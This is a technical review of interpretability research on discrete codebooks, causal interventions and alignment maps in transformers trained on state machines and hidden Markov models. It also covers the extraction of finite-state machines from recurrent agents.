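### What discreteness adds

The last MLP codebook in the hundred-state network has 247 active codes, so an experimenter could test all 247 × 246 = 60,762 substitutions of one code for another. Continuous activations have no such finite list of substitutions. But a code's effect may depend on the input, so the experimenter would still have to test the substitutions on many sampled walks.

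Fixed strength also removes an ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a single direction in a continuous activation can hold several features, distinguished by the sign or size of the value. In their example, a later layer computes three scores, $x$, $2x - 1$ and $5x - 7$, from the strength $x$ along one direction. The first score is highest when $x$ is below 1, the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and the third when $x$ is above 2. An experimenter who increased $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5 might think they were strengthening one feature when they were switching to another.

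They also contrast codes, which pass on nothing when they are off, with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions with continuous strengths. The penalty used to train many of these autoencoders favours small strengths without forcing them to zero, so weak activity can still carry information. This objection is weaker for sparse autoencoders that keep only the few largest strengths and set the rest to exactly zero. But the strengths they keep are still continuous, so the ambiguity of $x$ remains.

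Interventions on a discrete layer also need to be discrete. The earlier codebook has the four codes (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (−1,0), and it maps the activation (2,1) to (1,1). If an experimenter keeps the first number at 2 and sweeps the second from −3 to 3 before the quantiser, the nearest code is (1,0) below 0.5 and (1,1) above it. The sweep produces only two outputs, and every value above 0.5 produces the original one. An experimenter who tried only values above 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the second number has no effect.

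Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on five image datasets, three times each. Five kinds had a continuous representation of ten numbers, and the sixth was a VQ-VAE with 512 codes. They set one dimension of the representation at a time to values between −3 and 3 and measured the squared difference in the output image.

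| Dataset | Average effect in the VQ-VAE | Range across the five continuous models |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 0.17 | 5.0 to 8.2 |
| 3DShapes (rendered scenes) | 9.4 | 18.8 to 22.9 |
| MPI3D (objects in varied positions) | 1.7 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.3 | 14.5 to 15.9 |
| SmallNORB (grey-scale objects) | 1.8 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

On dSprites, only one of the VQ-VAE's ten dimensions had an effect above 1.0. Yet the VQ-VAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the six models on that dataset, so its decoder must have been using the codes. Roy and colleagues attribute the small effects to the quantiser snapping the altered values back to the nearest code. Counting how often each sweep changed the chosen code would test this directly. Roy and colleagues describe the effect as near zero on every dataset, but their figures support that only for dSprites. On SmallNORB, the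 VQ-VAE's effect was about three-quarters of the smallest effect among the continuous models. They propose replacing one codebook index with another as the proper intervention for VQ models, but leave it to future work.

### Redundant copies and routes around the codebook

A correct intervention can still have little effect if the network stores the variable in more than one place. Suppose a process has two states, and three layers each hold a code for the current state. Each layer adds 1 to the logit of the state it encodes, where a logit is a score that the network converts into a probability. If the original state has logit $a$ and the other state has logit $b$, the original state's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-(a-b)})$.

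| Layers swapped to the other state | Logit of the original state | Logit of the other state | Probability of the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.047 |

After a swap in one layer, the network still favours the original state. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only the top answer, so each layer would score zero for swaps between the two states, even though the three layers together completely determine the output. A weak effect from a single layer therefore doesn't show that the variable is unused. In the hundred-state network, swapping state codes in one MLP layer likewise had a much smaller effect than swapping them in all MLP layers.

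The apparent effect of a swap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Each swap changes the difference between the logits by 2, but the second swap lowers the probability by 0.46 and the other two lower it by only 0.22 each. An experimenter who measured probabilities might conclude that whichever layer they swapped second was the most important.

Deletion is weaker than substitution here because it removes one layer's contribution without adding an opposing one. Deleting one code leaves the logits at 2 and 0 and the probability at 0.881. Results from real networks may be even harder to interpret. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that earlier studies found that language models can compensate for ablated components, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a component was unused.

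The obvious remedy is to swap the codes in all three layers together. This can show that the set of codes controls the output, but not which layer matters. An experimenter can try all eight subsets of three layers, but 24 layers have about 16.8 million subsets.

An experimenter could find and swap redundant copies of the information, but no codebook can intercept information that travels through a bypass. The residual stream is one bypass, and attention creates another. Suppose the experimenter swaps the code at the final digit of 42, which leaves the earlier positions unchanged. At the next token, an attention head can attend to the digits 4 and 2, and later layers can recompute the state. The swap might then change one prediction but not the next.

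A bypass makes a negative result ambiguous but does less to undermine a positive one. Information about state 42 that travels around the codebook can weaken the effect of inserting the code for 17, but it wouldn't lead the network to predict 17's successors. If those predictions appear, the code is a plausible cause despite the bypass. If they don't, the experimenter can't tell whether the code is irrelevant or the network used another route. Closing the other routes makes a negative result more informative, as in the recurrent networks of Koul and colleagues, where all memory has to pass through the quantised units. Bypasses are a bigger problem for models that reason in hidden codes, because the part that writes the answer may still have access to the original question.

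### When codes and variables don't match

So far, each code has stood for one value of one variable, but Tamkin and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee this, and they found codes that held several features. Suppose a language model uses one code for both sport and an excited tone. Inserting it would affect both, but an experimenter who counted only sports words would report a success. To detect the other feature, the experimenter would also have to measure things that should stay the same if the hypothesis is true, such as tone. Tamkin and colleagues suggest larger codebooks, or a value of $k$ that varies with the input, but they don't know whether either would solve the problem.

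The reverse problem is that a feature can depend on a combination of codes. In their hypothetical example, codes 1 and 2 together stand for happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together stand for cars. They think elaborate schemes are unlikely, because the layer selects codes by simple similarity to the activation. This is only partly reassuring, since the layers before the codebook are also trained and can shape the activation so that it selects a useful set of codes.

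A layer with $k = 2$ and four codes, A, B, C and D, could signal state 1 with A and C or with B and D, and state 2 with A and D or with B and C. If the four pairs are equally common, each code appears equally often in both states, so knowing that A is active doesn't help predict the state. An experimenter who chose which codes to test by looking at the inputs that activate each one would therefore never choose A, even though replacing A with B always reverses the signal.

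Interventions can also create combinations that the network never produces on its own. The active codes in the hundred-state network's last three MLP codebooks allow about 239 million combinations. The test sequences contain about 1.3 million tokens, so at most 0.6% of those combinations can have occurred. Switching one layer to state 17 while leaving the others at state 42 gives the later layers contradictory information that they were not trained to handle. When $k$ is above 1, the problem can arise within a single codebook. In one of their steering experiments, Tamkin and colleagues inserted eight copies of one code. Ordinary inputs never produce the resulting sum, because the layer always selects different codes.

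Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have a similar weakness called leakage. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has red wings, and then identifies the species from those predictions alone. If the predictions are probabilities, the difference between 0.83 and 0.91 can carry information about the species that is unrelated to wing colour. An experimenter who sets the value to 1 then changes the concept and also erases that extra information. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 prevents leakage through graded values, as a codebook does. But a pattern of rounded concepts can still carry information unrelated to their names if the two parts of the model train together. A codebook starts without named concepts, so leakage there means instead that the experimenter's label covers only part of what the code conveys.

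### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

The causal abstraction criterion also has a weakness, which is easiest to see in networks without codebooks, where the experimenter has to find where a variable is stored. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers. Some of those numbers are supposed to hold the variable. To intervene, the experimenter applies the map, replaces those numbers with the ones from a source run, and reverses the map. Training adjusts the map until the interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

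Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, if the map can be any reversible function, this search can always succeed. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.
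- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an input-restricted abstraction of the network. Roughly, the proof works because every input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activation. For each intervention, the map can then choose an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map computes what the output should be, and the network only has to be able to produce it.

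The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so experiments also tested whether training could find one. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and ends with one of them giving something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed internal variable was the order in which the names appear. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, the most complex map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

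Linear maps gave more sensible scores, which roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly. If an experimenter restricts the map to linear functions, the result depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Without that restriction, success means very little. Testing whether the map generalises is a partial safeguard. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map failed, which suggests it had learned something about particular names.

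A codebook fixed before the test avoids much of this problem. Its training loss rewards accurate next-token predictions and faithful reconstruction and includes nothing about the experimenter's algorithm, whereas an alignment map is trained directly on the result it is supposed to test. A tight codebook also violates the assumption that different inputs stay distinguishable. There are 100,000 legal walks of four states, so a single code from a codebook of 10,000 can't distinguish them all. This protection disappears quickly as $k$ grows, because the possible sets of codes soon far outnumber the walks.

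An experimenter could still overfit badly by choosing labels according to which substitutions worked, since 247 codes and 100 states allow $100^{247}$ possible labellings. It is safer to assign labels from the inputs that activate each code, fix them, and then run the substitutions on new walks. Choosing layers or training runs by their substitution results carries the same risk. A fixed codebook may also divide up the network's activity in a way that doesn't match the variable. A failed test may then reflect a poor codebook, and a more flexible method might have found the variable.

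### Parasite features

Restricting the alignment map to linear functions doesn't remove every false positive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe parasite features, which the map creates by joining a direction that separates inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Intervening on such a feature creates a connection between the two directions that the network itself never makes.

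Suppose two numbers in an activation describe a sentence with a singular subject. The first is −2 if the subject is a man and 2 if it is a woman, and no later layer reads it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. It is always −1 here because the subject is singular. The base sentence, about a man, has the activation (−2, −1), and the source, about a woman, has (2, −1). Swapping only the first number doesn't change the verb. But if the alignment map selects the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes, copying the source's position along that diagonal adds 2 to both numbers. The base becomes (0, 1) and the verb turns plural, so gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

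Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps of this kind on real models. Their maps rotate the activation and then apply any reversible linear change to two of its values. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the maps could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model has an internal variable for the carry, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using the maps, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a place in Llama 3.1 8B where this intervention worked well. But when they moved activations around in the two dimensions that the map had identified, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one,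 and the perpendicular diagonal shifted the answer by ten. The two directions were not perpendicular for the grammatical number of the subject, a variable that the model did seem to use.

They also deleted both dimensions. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The drop is slightly larger than with random deletion, but far too small for a variable on which the tens digit depends. Intervening on the dimensions could control the answer, even though the model could compute it almost as well without them. They treat this as strong evidence that the feature was parasitic, but not proof, because the rest of the model might have compensated for the deletion. They add that the model may still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

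Code substitution does not let the experimenter choose a diagonal direction in activation space. The layer outputs the code's whole vector, which is the same whether the network selected the code or the experimenter inserted it. If the code for a female subject made plural verbs more likely, it would do so in ordinary sentences too, and training would tend to correct the error. A codebook is therefore less vulnerable than a trained alignment map to effects that appear only under intervention.

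The protection is incomplete because training corrects the network's final output, not the effect of each code. One layer's code could push towards the plural while a code in another layer, always active in the same sentences, pushed equally hard towards the singular. The pair would cause no errors on ordinary text. Changing only one of the codes would reveal an effect that normally cancels out, and the experimenter could mistake it for a rule the network follows. Copying every layer's codes from the same source run would keep such pairs together. But the more of the source run is copied, the less a matching output proves, since a complete copy would reproduce the source's output whatever the codes meant.

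## Transformers trained on sequences with known hidden states

To decide whether a code stands for a state, an experimenter has to know what the states are. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so researchers train small transformers on sequences from processes they have written themselves. Two experiments of this kind look for discrete states in opposite ways. Tamkin and colleagues built codebooks into a transformer and retrained it. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, left ordinary transformers unchanged and sorted their activations into groups afterwards. (X is the surname of the paper's only author, Abdullah X.)

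### TokFSM and the cost of quantising it

Tamkin and colleagues call the hundred-state process TokFSM. Each sequence is a walk 64 states long, which the network receives as 128 digits with no separators between states. The network has four layers with four attention heads each, and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

No network can predict every digit, because each successor is one of ten equally likely states. A transition therefore contains ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of unpredictable information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 1.15 nats per digit. The random starting state adds slightly more. The ordinary transformer's loss was 1.179 nats per digit, which is close to this limit.

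| Codebooks | Loss | Next digit correct | Legal transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only, k = 1, 2,000 codes | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1, 10,000 codes | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4, 2,000 codes | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16, 20,000 codes | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128, 20,000 codes | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

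Adding codebooks to the attention heads barely reduced performance, even with only one active code per codebook. Adding single-code codebooks to the MLP blocks raised the share of illegal transitions from 3% to 36%, but next-digit accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Accuracy measures only whether the top guess is correct, and even a good guess is often wrong in a random process.

All results on codes and substitutions below come from the model with 63.65% legal transitions. It is the easiest to intervene on because only one code is active per codebook. The model with k = 128 nearly matches the original, but each of its MLP codebooks activates 128 codes, as many as the layer has dimensions. Each codebook can pass on about 1,100 bits per token, compared with 14 bits for a single code chosen from 10,000.

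### Codes for states, and codes for what comes next

By looking at the digits that activated each code, Tamkin and colleagues found several families.

| Location | What activates the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | A particular digit | Any 1 |
| Last three MLP layers | The second digit of a particular state (a state code) | The 0 in state 40 |
| Last three MLP layers | A particular digit just after a particular state (a state-plus-digit code) | A 3 that follows state 82 |
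| Several attention heads | States that begin with a particular digit | 51, 52, 53 |
| One attention head in the third layer | A particular state and the digits after it | Digits on or after 59 |

Other codes had no recognisable pattern. The same MLP layer can hold a state code at one digit and a state-plus-digit code at the next, so a claim that a layer "stores the state" also needs to specify the position.

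They then tested the state codes as detectors. A code's precision is the share of its activations that occur in its state, and its recall is the share of that state's occurrences that activate it. For each state, they also searched for the best single neuron, with its threshold set to match the code's recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. This is good evidence that the codebooks separated features that no single neuron separates. It is weaker evidence that the information was hard to read before, because a linear probe could have combined all 128 neurons.

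Some codes cover several states. Tamkin and colleagues ran the network on all 100 two-digit beginnings and all 1,000 three-digit ones, and counted how many codes were active for only one beginning. The share of such codes was very high in the first layers and fell in later ones. When two combinations of state and digit shared a code, their next-digit probabilities were much more similar than those of a random pair. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers move from identifying the state to forming the prediction.

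The task makes this kind of merging likely. A state's ten successors begin with about seven different digits, so the first digit often leaves only one possible successor. With randomly chosen successors, this happens for about 60% of the combinations of state and first digit. The next digit is then certain, and since there are only ten digits, many of these combinations have the same next digit. A late code they share might mean "the next digit is 5" and carry no information about where the walk is. An experimenter who labelled that code with a state would describe some of the inputs that activate it but miss what it does.

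### Substituting one state for another

To test the codes causally, Tamkin and colleagues substituted codes that normally accompany a different state and averaged the results over 500 random changes of state. The score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

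Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$, which is zero when the distributions match and grows as $M$ gives less probability to outcomes that are common under $P$. They normalised the score so that the distance between the network's original prediction and the new state's distribution equals 1. After a swap, a score of 1 means that the prediction is no closer to the new state's distribution than it was before, and 0 means that it matches exactly.

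The scale is not proportional to how far the output has moved, though. Suppose the original state leads to a 3 or a 9 with equal probability, and the new state leads to a 9 or a 5. An output halfway between the two predictions scores 0.31. An output can therefore seem from its score to have moved most of the way to the new prediction while still keeping a good part of the original.

When Tamkin and colleagues swapped the state codes in the MLP layers together, the prediction shifted almost entirely to the new state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes worked even better, making the distribution almost identical to the target. Swapping the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The researchers conclude that several MLP layers share the information. If those layers hold redundant copies, we would expect changing only one to have a weak effect.

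Merely damaging the network would be unlikely to produce the right distribution for another state, so this is strong evidence that the codes jointly control the next digit. It is weaker evidence about the longer walk, because the attention code that stays active after state 59 suggests that the network also keeps a record of earlier states, which a swap at one digit may leave intact. Averaging over 500 changes could also hide individual codes that fail.

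The larger limitation is that this network makes an illegal transition more than a third of the time. Another experiment also gives some reason to doubt that the original network computes in the same way. When the researchers froze the original network and trained only codebooks on its attention heads, 58.48% of transitions were legal, compared with 96.39% when the network was trained too. So the original activations did not already fit a discrete layer well, at least not one that this training could find. No one seems to have independently replicated the substitutions.

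### Hidden states that the input never spells out

TokFSM is convenient because the digits name the state. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the observer receives only symbols. At each step, the process emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to a new state with probabilities that also depend only on the current one. X used HMMs with four states and six symbols, and this transition table $T$:

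| Current state | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 | Moves to state 3 | Moves to state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | never |
| State 2 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| State 3 | never | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| State 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

An ideal observer keeps a belief $b_t$, the probability of each state given the symbols before step $t$. If row $i$ of a table $E$ holds the symbol probabilities for state $i$, the best prediction for the next symbol is $b_t E$. A good predictor therefore needs a continuous internal variable, even though the process has only four states.

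The experiment has three versions, which differ only in how clearly the symbols indicate the state. State 1 emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version. The ideal observer identifies the current state correctly only 55.7%, 51.7% and 38.0% of the time in these versions, respectively. In the hard version, this is hardly better than always guessing state 3, which the process occupies about 37% of the time.

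X trained five two-layer transformers on each version, with a 64-dimensional residual stream and sequences of 40 symbols. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer's, and all 15 networks reached that point. They predict their process much better than the single-code TokFSM model predicts its own.

### Sorting ordinary activations into four groups

X recorded activations from new sequences and divided them into four groups with k-means. He matched each group to a state using the true labels, then froze the groups and applied them to sequences not used in the clustering. He estimated the transition table $\hat{T}$ by counting how often one group followed another. The score is the KL divergence of each row of $\hat{T}$ from the true row, averaged over the four rows, so lower is better. A table with 0.25 in every cell, which contains no information about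 the process, would score 0.367.

| Source of the groups | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| The last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Trained transformer, with group labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the trained network does much better than the shuffled and random labels, but only slightly better than an identical network with random weights (0.114 against 0.120), and across five runs that difference is well within chance. This may be because even an untrained transformer's activations preserve the most recent symbol, which in the easy version is strong evidence about the state. The recovered table reflects real structure that training didn't create.

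The medium version gives better evidence of learning, because the trained network beat the untrained one in every run, by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, the groups contain no useful information about the transitions.

The control based on the last four symbols is less informative than it looks, because it scored far worse than random labels, which suggests that k-means handles raw lists of symbols badly. When X instead used a linear probe to predict the ideal observer's belief, the last four symbols did as well as the trained activations or better in all three versions, and the untrained network did roughly the same. The probe explained 92.5% of the variance in the easy version, but these comparisons mean that the high score is very little evidence of what the network learned.

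Another of his checks doesn't require naming the states. If the groups behave like the states of a Markov chain, the previous group should help predict the next one, and the group before that should add little. In the easy version, knowing the previous group lowered the prediction loss by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the one before it lowered the loss by only another 0.011. In the medium version, the reductions were 0.032 and 0.005 nats. In the hard version, even the previous group was essentially no help, so the groups did not form a chain.

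X also tried a sparse autoencoder, hoping it would separate the states better. It scored 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416, no better than the raw activations in the easy version and worse in the others. He tried only one small autoencoder with fixed settings, so this is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

### Swapping activations between sequences

X then ran two kinds of intervention. In a donor swap, he replaced an activation with one from a different sequence and measured how much the output changed. If the groups are meaningful, a donor from the same group should change the output only slightly. In state forcing, he replaced the activation with a group's average activation and measured the distance between the network's output and the exact symbol probabilities for the corresponding state.

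| Measurement (KL divergence, in nats) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, donor from the same group | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Output change, donor from a different group | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Distance from the target, no intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from the target, correct group average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from the target, wrong group average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

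In the easy version, a donor from a different group changed the output 27 times as much as a donor from the same group. The ratio was about 11 in the medium version and 3 in the hard one. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because the states in the hard version emit similar symbols, so switching between them can't change the prediction much. The KL divergence between the symbol probabilities of states 1 and 2 is about 2.5 nats in the easy version and 0.07 in the hard one, a 36-fold drop. But the difference between the effects of the two kinds of donor fell by a factor of more than 100, so similar symbols probably don't explain the whole decline.

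State forcing gives a clearer result in the hard version. The correct group average and the wrong one brought the output almost equally close to the target, so the choice of group had no detectable effect.

Even in the easy version, forcing removed only about 60% of the distance to the target. The transition table explains some of the shortfall. The target assumes that the process is certainly in the chosen state, but an observer predicting the next symbol can never be sure of the state, because the process has just moved. The chance of moving to state 1 is at most 70% from any state, so the ideal belief in state 1 never exceeds 70%. For state 4 the limit is 25%. Even at 70% belief in state 1, the easy version's prediction is about 0.18 nats from the target, so X compared the network with outputs that a well-trained network should never produce.

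The location of the intervention also limits what these results can show. X calls the site resid_post_1, which, by the usual convention of counting layers from zero, is the residual stream after the second and last layer. If so, only the final readout comes after the intervention, and inserting a donor's activation just produces the donor's prediction. The donor test then shows that activations in the same group lead to similar predictions, but not whether an earlier part of the network computes with four states.

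*Markovian Circuit Tracing* is a small preprint and should carry limited weight. X first posted it in May 2026 and later replaced the design and the main results. He set the protocol before the final 15 runs but added the untrained control for the transition tables afterwards. He tried a second transition table and found the same decline, with scores of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466 against 0.408 for random labels. He set the number of clusters to four in advance to match the number of states, so the clustering would have returned four groups however smoothly the activations varied.

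### Imposed states and discovered ones

The codebook experiment shows that a transformer can be made to compute with discrete states, and that someone who knows the codes can then move it from one state to another. However, the modified network predicts worse than the original. The clustering experiment studies good predictors without changing them, and the discrete description fits them only in some conditions. In the condition with the best transition table, an untrained network produced nearly the same table.

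Some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the codebooks. In TokFSM, two digits determine the state exactly. In the HMMs, the state is always uncertain, and a network that discarded this uncertainty would predict worse. Neither experiment applied its method to the other's task. Clustering the activations of the ordinary TokFSM transformer would show whether they form discrete groups without codebooks. Training codebooks on the hard HMM would show how much accuracy a network loses when it has to approximate its probabilities over hidden states with discrete codes.

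Other experiments support the view that ordinary transformers represent beliefs as graded quantities. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a four-layer transformer that Shai, Marzen and colleagues had trained in 2024 on a three-state HMM. They ran it on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so their probes could not fit sampling noise. They then tried to move the network's belief in small steps and compared its output with the exact prediction for each new belief.

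Their first probe was an ordinary least-squares fit. It recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, yet steering along its directions had virtually no effect. They then added a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Along any one of the main axes of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the belief along that axis, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Without the penalty, an axis along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one axis with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The network's output did not depend on it.

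| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that decoded the belief best was about a hundred times worse at changing it than the probe Emneby and colleagues selected for steering. They chose the selected probe's ridge penalty by its steering results, so its success is partly due to selection, although they fitted each candidate probe only to decode beliefs. Distributed alignment search, which they trained directly on interventions, found similar directions. The activations again come from just before the final readout, so the experiment shows which directions the readout uses but not how earlier layers compute the belief.

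Their successful interventions moved the predictions gradually from one belief to another, as expected for a continuous variable. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) similarly reports that, in transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents, mixing part of a different belief into the activation produced intermediate predictions. A code can't be partly substituted in this way, because a single active code must be either the old one or the new one.

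### Solving the task without tracking the state

A transformer may also predict an HMM's output well without maintaining a state or a belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that a one-layer network with one attention head was enough for a three-state HMM. The network attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. An experimenter could still decode something like a belief from such a network, because recent symbols carry information about the state. For this reason, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares language models with predictors that use only the most recent symbols.

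Dai and colleagues also gave HMM sequences to language models that had never trained on them. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the ideal belief, but replacing the entire activation at the tested position failed to shift the prediction as intended. Qwen-3-1.7B showed the same pattern only in its earliest layers, and only when the process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy. Predicting such a process requires combining many past symbols, so later layers may well be collecting the evidence from other positions. The activation at one position would then be a readable copy that the network doesn't need.

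State machines without hidden symbols also allow shortcuts. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of shuffles. The models combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, sometimes after working out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd. The researchers found no evidence that the models updated the order after each shuffle. With the pairing method, the early layers at a late position hold the combined effect of the last few shuffles, and the current order appears only in later layers. An experimenter who expected to find the order in every layer would wrongly conclude from the early ones that the model doesn't track it.

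The result may differ when the model writes out its intermediate steps. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found groups of late MLP neurons that promoted the correct next state. A single MLP layer was responsible for 72% of the increase in that state's score. This evidence, from a model without codebooks, fits the TokFSM finding that MLP layers hold most of the state information.

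A network sometimes tracks a coarser variable than the one the experimenter has in mind. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to keep a running product of symmetry operations, such as permutations. One task had 12 possible states, which fall into three classes of four. On long sequences, a transformer identified the class correctly 99.96% of the time but the exact state only 24.98% of the time, because it spread its probability almost evenly over the four states in the class. Swapping one state for another in the same class should therefore not change the network's output, so the network would fail a swap test for the 12 states but might pass one for the three classes.

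Recurrent networks can learn coarse states too. Zhang and Li studied six of them partway through training on a task with 60 states, when the networks were tracking 20 classes of three states each. They copied part of the hidden state from one sequence into another, then let the second sequence continue with its own inputs. Copying three directions was enough to change the class in four of the networks, and seven were enough in the other two. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the class that the copied directions implied. When they copied everything except those directions, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions stayed with the second sequence's original class.

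This test is more demanding than a swap just before the readout, because the copied class had to persist through many further updates. Although the networks had no codebooks, the classes were discrete enough to predict what would happen. But a recurrent network that imitates a discrete process need not have discrete internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that imitate HMMs by moving along continuous orbits sustained by noise.

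## Recurrent agents converted into finite-state machines

Researchers first turned recurrent networks into finite-state machines by grouping their hidden states after training. They trained a network on strings from a formal language, recorded its hidden states and divided the hidden-state space into cells with a regular grid or a clustering algorithm. Each cell became a state of the machine, and each move between cells became a transition. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a finer division, giving every input sequence its own state, and merges two states once the network can no longer distinguish them.

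In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth reported in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* that some networks formed clusters of hidden states on their own, but that these states became unstable as test strings grew longer. They therefore forced the hidden state to be discrete during training. *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* describes their network as moving its hidden state at every step to the nearest corner of a hypercube, so that each unit is either 0 or 1. The drawback of grouping the states after training instead is that training does not account for the grouping.

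A finite-state machine built by sorting is a separate object that approximates the network. Switching its state doesn't change the network, so the result is only a prediction about the network. Koul and colleagues instead put their quantised autoencoder into the path that carries the network's memory from one step to the next, so changing the pattern of units in the autoencoder changes what the rest of the network receives. Zeng and colleagues also had discrete units inside their network, but they trained the network from scratch, so they couldn't use it to explain a continuous network that was already trained.

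### Tasks with known memory requirements

Koul and colleagues began with three tasks for which they knew the smallest correct finite-state machine. In each task, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the mode. Its only input at each step is a number between 0 and 1.

| Task | What the agent needs | States needed | Observations needed |
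|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | The current number, which always reveals the mode | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | Memory, because the numbers are noise and the modes follow a fixed sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | Both, because the number reveals the mode only when the mode begins | 10 | 4 |

The original networks imitated the optimal player perfectly. For each task, the experimenters inserted quantised layers in four combinations of sizes, which gave 12 modified networks. After fine-tuning where necessary, 11 scored perfectly, and the finite-state machines extracted from them matched the true machines. The other, a Tracker network, scored 98%, and its machine had 50 states instead of 10. It played perfectly with only one of its two quantised layers inserted, so the failure came from the combined error of the two layers.

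The next test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark in which a network accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s. The fifth grammar accepts a string if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A machine for it needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even. With 16 quantised memory units, the network was 100% accurate and used 316 patterns, which the experimenters reduced to the correct four states. With 8 units it was 96% accurate, and this small error rate was enough to keep its 192 patterns from reducing to fewer than 115 states.

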